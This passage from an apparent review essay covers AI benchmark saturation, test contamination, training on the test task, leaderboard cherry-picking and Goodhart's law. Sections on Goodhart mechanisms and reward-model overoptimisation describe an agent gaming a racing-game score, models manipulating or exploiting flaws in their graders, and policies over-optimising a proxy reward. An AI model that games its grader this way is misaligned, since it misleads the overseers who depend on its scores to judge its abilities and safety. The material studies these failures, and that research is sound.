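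Fithian's method uses item response theory, which places tasks and models on one scale according to which models solve which tasks. Researchers can use this scale to link an old test to a new one if enough models have been tested on both. The method assumes that models mostly agree on which tasks are hard. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the average correlation between models in which tasks they completed was about 0.73. However, the scale's units are less intuitive than hours.

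### When the long tasks run out

A time horizon has no maximum, but any set of tasks used to measure it does, because finding the point where success falls to 50% requires tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves. With *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR tried to restore a mix of both by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. It also moved to different software for running the tests. The number of tasks taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the other 26.

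The longer tasks made the estimates for the most capable models more precise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, rose from 289 minutes to 320, and the upper end of its interval fell from 1,268 minutes to 729. The doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the faster doubling mostly to the new selection of tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones.

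The extra room lasted only weeks, until Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model had nearly saturated the tasks. Of the 19 that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few clear failures, the data could not rule out a much longer horizon, so the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

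Saturation makes scores on METR's benchmark imprecise, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it pushes them close together. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. But the list of tasks a model solved may still be informative when its summary score no longer is. Cotra, who works at METR, also declined to take the 12-hour figure literally, but drew a firm conclusion from the individual results. In January Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March considered that much too low. The model had already solved most of the long tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

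In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next large revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgment, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is well past Cotra's January forecast but short of Cotra's March guess of 100 hours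 or more, although the tasks have changed since then.

Extending the scale to longer tasks gets increasingly expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take the time off. Estimating the times is cheaper, but the resulting horizon is only as accurate as the estimates.

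Cotra also doubts that hours of human work are a meaningful unit for very long tasks. One person has to debug a failing test alone because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide up a month-long project. METR already does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. If most large software projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that reliably handles 80 hours of work might be able to handle projects of almost any size, and longer horizons would add little. Cotra thinks splitting projects up this way probably won't fully work, because doing it well is itself a long task. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring the time a large team would need instead.

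### Safety tests that no longer rule anything out

Many leading developers have committed to using measurements of specific abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, as Kwa and colleagues note. Such a test is most useful when the model fails. Suppose a company wants to show that its model couldn't carry out a long cyberattack on its own. It can't stage the real attack, so it sets shorter exercises that any capable attacker would have to manage. If the model fails most of them, the company has good reason to believe it couldn't carry out the attack. If the model passes them all, the test is saturated and the company loses that evidence of safety. It still doesn't know whether the model could carry out the attack, because passing the shorter exercises is only weak evidence that it could.

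METR's figures show how quickly this can happen. A policy might require extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 24 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the confidence interval ran from about 2.8 to 12.2 hours, so the company could have ruled out the threshold with reasonable confidence. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A company that went by the best estimate, 12 hours, would not add the safeguards, but one that required the whole interval to lie below 24 hours would have to. The policy therefore needs to specify the rule before the results come in, because a planned release date could influence the choice.

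The choice of success rate matters too. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time but only four reliably. The number solved reliably is more relevant to a firm that wants to hand over its work. A safety assessment should give more weight to the 14, because someone misusing a model can often try again after a failure.

A company with a saturated test can build a harder one, act as if the model had crossed the threshold, or base its case on something else, such as expert judgment or the strength of its safeguards. Building a harder test takes time that a release schedule may not allow. Even to run an existing test, METR needs at least one to two weeks per model, mainly because it has to repair failed runs and have people check suspicious ones. In a May 2026 update to its page, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate.

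Legal rules change even more slowly. Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in governance often can't be updated as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They cite Article 51 of the EU's AI Act as an example of benchmarks informing high-stakes decisions. They consider the worst case to be a saturated benchmark that was never a valid test, because it gives people false confidence that a question about a model's abilities has been answered.

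That risk is greatest for tests of good behaviour, where a high score looks reassuring. Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often rank models differently, so a near-perfect score on one is weak evidence of how a model handles other kinds of requests. A regulator might still see no need for further testing if a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests in one benchmark.

### Harder, fresher and adversarial tests

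The usual response to saturation is a harder test. Humanity's Last Exam appeared in early 2025 as a successor to MMLU, and the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the leading score was 44.7%, according to Lee. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose even faster. Harder tests restore the gaps between models' scores, but developers who adopt one will probably have to replace it.

Adding questions of the same difficulty also helps up to a point. A tester would need about 5,300 questions to distinguish a model that scores 98% from one that scores 98.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming each model answers a separate sample. Fewer would be enough if both models answered the same questions. But adding questions doesn't help if 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, because that error rate is twice the gap between the models' scores.

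Some designers keep a test hard by choosing questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions this way, and Kwa and colleagues point out that this biases comparisons with people, since nobody removed the questions that people find easy. The filter can also distort comparisons between models, because a question included because one model failed it puts that model at a disadvantage against a model with different weaknesses. Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys.

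On Dynabench, a platform for building tests, people keep collecting new adversarial examples as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues recommend this approach, along with periodic refreshes and rotating hidden subsets. They suggest that a changing benchmark is harder to optimise for than a fixed one, but their evidence is qualitative. They did not compare how quickly refreshed and fixed benchmarks saturate.

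Refreshing a test with new questions can show whether old scores depended on leaked answers, but it doesn't reduce saturation unless the new questions are harder. If they are equally difficult, a model that scored 95% last month without having seen the answers will score about 95% again.

Refreshing a benchmark makes old and new scores harder to compare. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 with Time Horizon 1.1, although the model hadn't changed. A reader who compared GPT-4's old figure with a new model's figure from the revised tasks would underestimate the progress between them. Running the old models on the new tasks solves this, but METR did so for only 14 of its 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Exam boards often handle the same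 problem by reusing some questions from one year's paper in the next. AI benchmarks can do that too, but the reused questions may be the ones most likely to have leaked.

Keeping a test private reduces that risk but makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders found many of the wrong answer keys and overly strict graders in public benchmarks because they could read the questions. Privacy also limits which models a tester can run. METR, for example, can run an open model on its private tasks only after finding a suitable provider that will retain no data.

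These remedies work best together. Harder tasks restore the gaps between models' scores, a hidden portion helps detect leaks, and some shared questions allow comparison between one version and the next. Akhtar and colleagues add that designers should decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Otherwise a company can keep quoting a test that no longer distinguishes between models, or drop it just as a rival catches up.

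### When saturation is success

Sometimes a benchmark saturates because models have learned to do what it tests. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. They see it as a sign of real progress when the benchmark is valid and the top models are near its true ceiling. Saturation is a problem if the models still differ in ways that matter and the test has become too coarse or too narrow to detect the differences.

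An analyst can check why models score near the top of a benchmark. If they do about as well on new questions of the same kind, memorised answers probably don't explain the high scores. If experts read the remaining failures and find mostly faulty questions, the models have probably reached the benchmark's ceiling. If the failures are real and concentrated in one type of question, the average obscures a weakness that a separate score for that type will show.

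Buyers often need to know only whether a system is accurate enough, not how it ranks. A firm that wants to sort scanned forms by their handwritten digits can treat five systems that all score 99.7% on a valid test as accurate enough, and choose between them on price or speed. It can also keep running the saturated test on every new version, since a drop from 99.7% to 97% would be an early sign that an update had broken something.

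## How scores rise without a matching rise in ability

A benchmark score can rise because a model's training data contained the test questions, because its developer trained it on tasks of the same type, or because the developer tried many versions and published the best result. In each case, the score can rise more than the ability it is meant to measure. A check that detects one of these causes can miss the other two.

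### How test questions get into training data

Contamination usually happens without deliberate cheating, because developers train models on text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate in papers, code repositories and forums. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes less direct routes. Training and test examples can come from the same source, and a training set can contain near-copies of test items or material derived from a benchmark.

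Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, appeared word for word in one of the training sets. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

Developers usually try to keep test questions out of training data by deleting passages that share a long run of words or characters with a question. These filters catch exact copies but miss most reworded ones. For example, MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same job under different names. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the reworded duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5%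 of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. All the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

A search of only 1% of the pretraining text found at least one reworded duplicate of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the CodeForces problems. Whether all of these duplicates count as contamination is debatable, because some problems, such as flattening a list, are standard exercises that a programmer could fairly have practiced before.

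In one experiment, researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half, but stayed flat on a related test built on detective stories. Accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points when reworded duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the team's estimate of their natural rate. The model seems to have learned how to do MuSR, but little that helped elsewhere. However, Olmo 3 scores close to chance on the detective test, so an improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. The experiment shows that such duplicates can raise scores, but the team found no MuSR duplicates in the actual training data, so they may not have affected published MuSR scores.

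### Three ways to detect it

One way to detect contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models.

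The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, so the team matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. Annotators who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from the old test, compared with 4.4 from the new one. Two models that predate GSM8K also each scored about the same on both tests.

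Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Almost all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked questions explain only part of these drops. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's test questions, a sign that it had seen them. The correlation between this likelihood and the drop was 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but was not especially likely to generate the questions, and the team suspects that its training rewards carried information about the solutions. The Llemma models lost almost nothing on GSM1k, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training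 data.

A fresh test can also miss a problem. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy rose equally on seen and unseen items, so it probably would not have dropped on new items written the same way. A test also stops being fresh once its items become public.

Rewording existing questions to check for contamination takes less work than writing new ones. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reproduces results from a check of this kind, in which a significantly lower score on the paraphrased version is a sign of possible contamination. A newer coding test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some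 of that drop may be unrelated to familiarity, since a changed requirement can make a task harder. Paraphrasing can also miss contamination, because a model that learned a problem from a reworded copy doesn't depend on the original wording.

The third method is to ask a model to complete a test item from memory. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly filled in missing parts of test items much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated problems. They sometimes succeeded on the new problems too, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the item.

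Reciting whole questions is much stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, though none of them were in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions. The copied text included the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the problems.

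This method misses any question that a model has seen but doesn't recite. It can also occasionally flag a question that the model hasn't seen. It flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande for all four models, but that test's items come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one half of a pair by altering the other.

To estimate the effect on scores, the study marked every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The correction is severe because it assumes that a model could not have solved any question it recited. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions, and its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. To score 17.2% from the remaining 19.9% of questions, it must have answered about 86% of them correctly, compared with about 92% of those it recited.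 That gap of about six points is far smaller than the 74 points that the correction removed, though it may underestimate the effect of having seen the questions, since ERNIE could have seen the others too without reciting them.

Signs of recall also appear in finished assistants. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, grades models with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated a rule from those tests that was not in its instructions, while its predecessor did so on one. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model might guess some of the rules, such as the vocal ranges of a four-part choir, which are in any harmony textbook. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites stronger evidence from Schaeffer and Räuker. After they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the rule.

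*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M, 2026) compared three methods for detecting contamination on MMLU and concluded that no single one was adequate. A text-matching search flagged 13.8% of 513 sampled questions as contaminated. The figures for single subjects are less reliable because the sample averages only nine questions per subject. The 66.7% reported for philosophy could come from about six flagged questions.

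### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a developer abandoning a contaminated benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. Other tests checked for more than the description specified. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

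If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, just above the best model's 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from a later release of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the full benchmark, equal to the improvement in the best score over the previous six months.

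OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns for each. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the exact fix, down to the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples of recall but no estimate of how many tasks each model had memorised. In February 2026 it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer leaks and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

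OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation as well, this time mainly because of faulty tasks. Engineers judged 249 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, an automated review with human supervision found 200, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. The best model had scored 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten of those points came from broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix succeeds. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

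### Training for the type of test

A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about a benchmark when preparing a model, such as adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text or choosing the mix of text that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a deliberate version, which ranks documents by similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps the top 10%.

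Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, some that developers had trained before November 2023 and some after, when reports of such practices became common. To compare old and new models at equal computing power, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

Here *r* is the score from random guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, and *c* is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead. The team then gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or maths problems and measured θ again.

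As a check, they recreated the lead artificially. They trained one copy of each older model on the task, left the other alone, and compared the two groups. Then they trained both groups further to see whether the difference would disappear.

| Difference in accuracy, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal preparation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
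| Older models with task training over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal preparation | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Leaked answers could also have produced the result in the first row, so the team changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the standard method picks the option that the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. When the team converted MMLU from multiple choice to the other format, the newer models' lead disappeared. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more.

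Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues favour giving all models equal preparation over banning the practice. They compare the practice to high-altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers let everyone train that way.

Whether the extra points count as inflation depends on what the buyer needs. Skill at multiple choice is of little use outside exams, but a model that has practised maths problems is better at solving them. It would still be a mistake to conclude that its developer has found a better way to build models, because any rival could get the same gain from the same practice. Newer models may also have advantages that this comparison leaves out. For example, Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B for a similar amount of pretraining, but it is much smaller and so far cheaper to run.

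A tester can apply this correction only to models that outsiders can train. It also measures how good a model could become, which matters less to a firm that will use the model as delivered. The result also depends on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

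Wang and Heckel's alternative needs almost no training data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model is trained first on a single question with a known answer, then on the test questions without the answer key, where it is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that developers had trained further for reasoning. Those versions had led the original model by an average of 27 points, but after this training the lead almost vanished. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage.

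Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But the preparation they gave the original model was reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like the training that some of the improved versions had received, so it may also have taught the model to reason better. The model did nearly as well on questions held out of the preparation, which rules out simple memorisation but fits either explanation.

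### Reporting the best of many results

Scores are partly luck, so a developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the highest score will usually publish a lucky one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes.

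The team traced 27 unreleased models on the site to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten. Developers could see the test results and did not have to publish them.

Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that each measured rating differs from the true one by random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of the 27 ratings will on average exceed the true rating by

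10 × ∫ *x* · 27 · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)²⁶ d*x* ≈ 10 × 2.0 = 20 points

where φ is the normal density and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one result falls below *x* standard deviations. The term in the middle is the probability that one of the 27 versions lands at *x* while the other 26 fall below it. Most of the benefit comes early. Ten versions would already gain about 15 points, and 50 would gain only about 22.

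Noise of 10 points is realistic for a new rating. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals extended about 21 points to either side, which implies a standard error of just over 10.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects to this example and much else. It points out that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can gain from noise alone by picking the best of several results.

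The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues give two conflicting figures from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena replied that the simulation's spread was arbitrary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In the calculation above, an 11-point gain would imply noise of about 5 points, and Meta would then gain about 10 points from its 27 versions.

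LMArena adds that the gain fades as new votes come in. If luck inflates a model's score over the 3,000 votes it enters the leaderboard with, its undeserved advantage roughly halves after 3,000 new votes and falls to a tenth after 27,000. The ranking is therefore least reliable just after a launch, when it gets the most attention.

Collecting new votes corrects only for luck in a model's rating. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may have reflected a real difference between the versions. LMArena thinks it is good for a benchmark to help developers find their best model, but the version that Arena voters like best may not be the one that other people get. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard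 had been customised for human preference. LMArena then added the openly released version as a separate entry.

Private testing also gives developers more of the users' prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one version of a model on the site and 19.4% with three. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on it.

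Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a developer releases one of them, the site marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which addresses the problem of lucky votes. Singh and colleagues also asked the site to publish every result and cap the number of private versions, but the policy includes neither change.

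The same selection can happen with any benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used one standard prompt for all models on GSM8K, and warn that some of their scores are therefore lower than the ones developers published. Companies can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will lead on about ten by luck, and either company could report only those tests when it launches its model. Readers can't correct for this selection unless they know how many versions, prompts and tests the company tried.

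### Do rankings survive?

Inflated scores would matter less if they did not change how the models rank. The ranking largely held when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). On one version of the new test, none of the 11 best models moved by more than one place. On that version, the models' scores also fell by only 0.5 to 0.8 points when any of their five best guesses could count as correct.

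The closest equivalent for language models is GSM1k, where scores dropped unevenly. Some Phi and Mistral models lost several points while Claude and GPT models lost almost none, so two models with the same score on GSM8K could have quite different scores on the new problems. This is consistent with Hardt's argument that differences in training data can change the rankings of language models.

Model rankings also change from one language benchmark to another. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After every model had received the same training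 for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The extra training may itself have created this agreement, since the new rankings might mostly reflect how well each model learns from it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt partly answer this objection by showing that, for base models, how well a model predicted text before the extra training also predicted its results afterwards. At least some of the order was therefore there from the start. However, none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a leading company's model unless the company lets them train it, so buyers of those models still have to rely on rankings that mix ability with preparation.

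## What happens to a score under optimisation

Optimisation is any systematic search for a higher score. A developer optimises when it trains a model on a grader's verdicts, tunes the model's settings or picks the best of many versions. Economists and psychologists described how such a search can distort a measure long before AI developers ran into the problem.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). He was writing about relationships between money, interest rates and spending that governments hoped to use to steer the economy. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.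 *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law is not about chance correlations. The original pattern may be genuine, but it depends on the institutions of its time. Similarly, high benchmark scores may indicate useful models until developers start training for the benchmark.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell gave the example of school tests, which are useful indicators when teachers aim at general competence. When scores become the goal, the tests become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

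### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. One of these, regressional Goodhart, occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Taller people tend to be better players, but the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional at basketball than in height. A company that submits 27 versions of a model to a leaderboard and publishes the best result makes the same kind of choice, because the best score is partly luck.

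In extremal Goodhart, the search goes beyond the range in which anyone had observed the correlation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the example of an AI agent that learned to get a high score in a racing game without completing the course. Among ordinary players, points had presumably correlated with progress round the track. *Embedded Agency* describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

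Causal Goodhart arises when a proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to favour length. A model trained against this grader will write longer answers that are no better.

The fourth mechanism is adversarial Goodhart, in which adversaries try to game the proxy (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). The adversary may be a company that tunes a special version of its model for a leaderboard, or the model itself, if it finds a way to manipulate its grader. Goodhart later studied such manipulation with Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). For instance, when lenders use machine learning to score borrowers, borrowers can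 work to change the data the lender sees. Hennessy and Goodhart found that statisticians who ignore how much effort this takes choose scoring rules that are worse for society, and that averaging several models reduces the harm.

Each mechanism needs a different check. A tester who suspects that a grader rewards length can pad some answers with empty sentences and see whether their scores rise. Repeating the test with new questions would correct for a lucky score but would not reveal this bias, because the grader would reward length on the new questions too.

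### How much of a high score is real

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the law in a very simple model:

score = quality + error

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. If an analyst knows only their sum, there is no reason to attribute more of a high score to one than to the other. On average, then, each accounts for half of the amount by which the score exceeds the mean. For any two variances, the formula is:

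expected gain in quality = gain in score × var(quality) / ( var(quality) + var(error) )

Suppose models have an average quality of 50 points, and that quality and the error in their scores both have a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that scores 70 has an expected quality of only 60, so on average half of its 20-point lead over the average model is real. If the error had a standard deviation of 5 points, that share would be 80%.

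This kind of failure is fairly mild. An analyst who knows the variances can correct for it by discounting every high score, and choosing from more candidates still raises quality, though by less than it raises the score. With equal variances, the top scorer among 100 models would on average score about 35 points above the mean, and its quality would be about 18 points above the mean. For the top scorer among 10,000, the figures would be about 54 and 27.

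The outcome can be very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. A grader might be off by a few points on most answers but occasionally give a worthless one an enormous score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, usually one of them is extreme, rather than both being fairly large. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the extreme quantity is almost always the error.

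The table below compares normal error with a heavy-tailed error of the same variance. Quality is normally distributed in both cases, and all figures are distances above the average, in standard deviations of quality. The heavy-tailed error has the density 2 / (π(1 + *x*²)²).

| Score | Expected quality with normal error | Expected quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
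| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

Up to a score of about three, heavy-tailed error does no more harm than normally distributed error. Above that, expected quality falls as the score rises, and a model that scores 10 is probably worse than one that scores 2. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds the same reversal when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In that case, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. If quality had the thicker tail instead, the highest scores would mostly reflect real quality.

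A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so its error is bounded, but a rare flaw in the grader can have much the same effect as unbounded error. Suppose one system in 100,000 deserves full marks, while one in 1,000 finds a flaw that gives full marks regardless of quality. About 99% of the systems with full marks will have used the flaw.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is also doubtful for AI, because a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in a grader. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without this assumption.

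### Training too hard against a reward model

To teach a language model to give answers that people like, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can score millions of answers without a person judging each one. Through reinforcement learning, the language model learns to produce answers that score well, but the reward model is only a proxy for people's preferences.

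Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this training continues. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers, without using those scores in the optimisation. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest.

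The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula describes the gold score's gain:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

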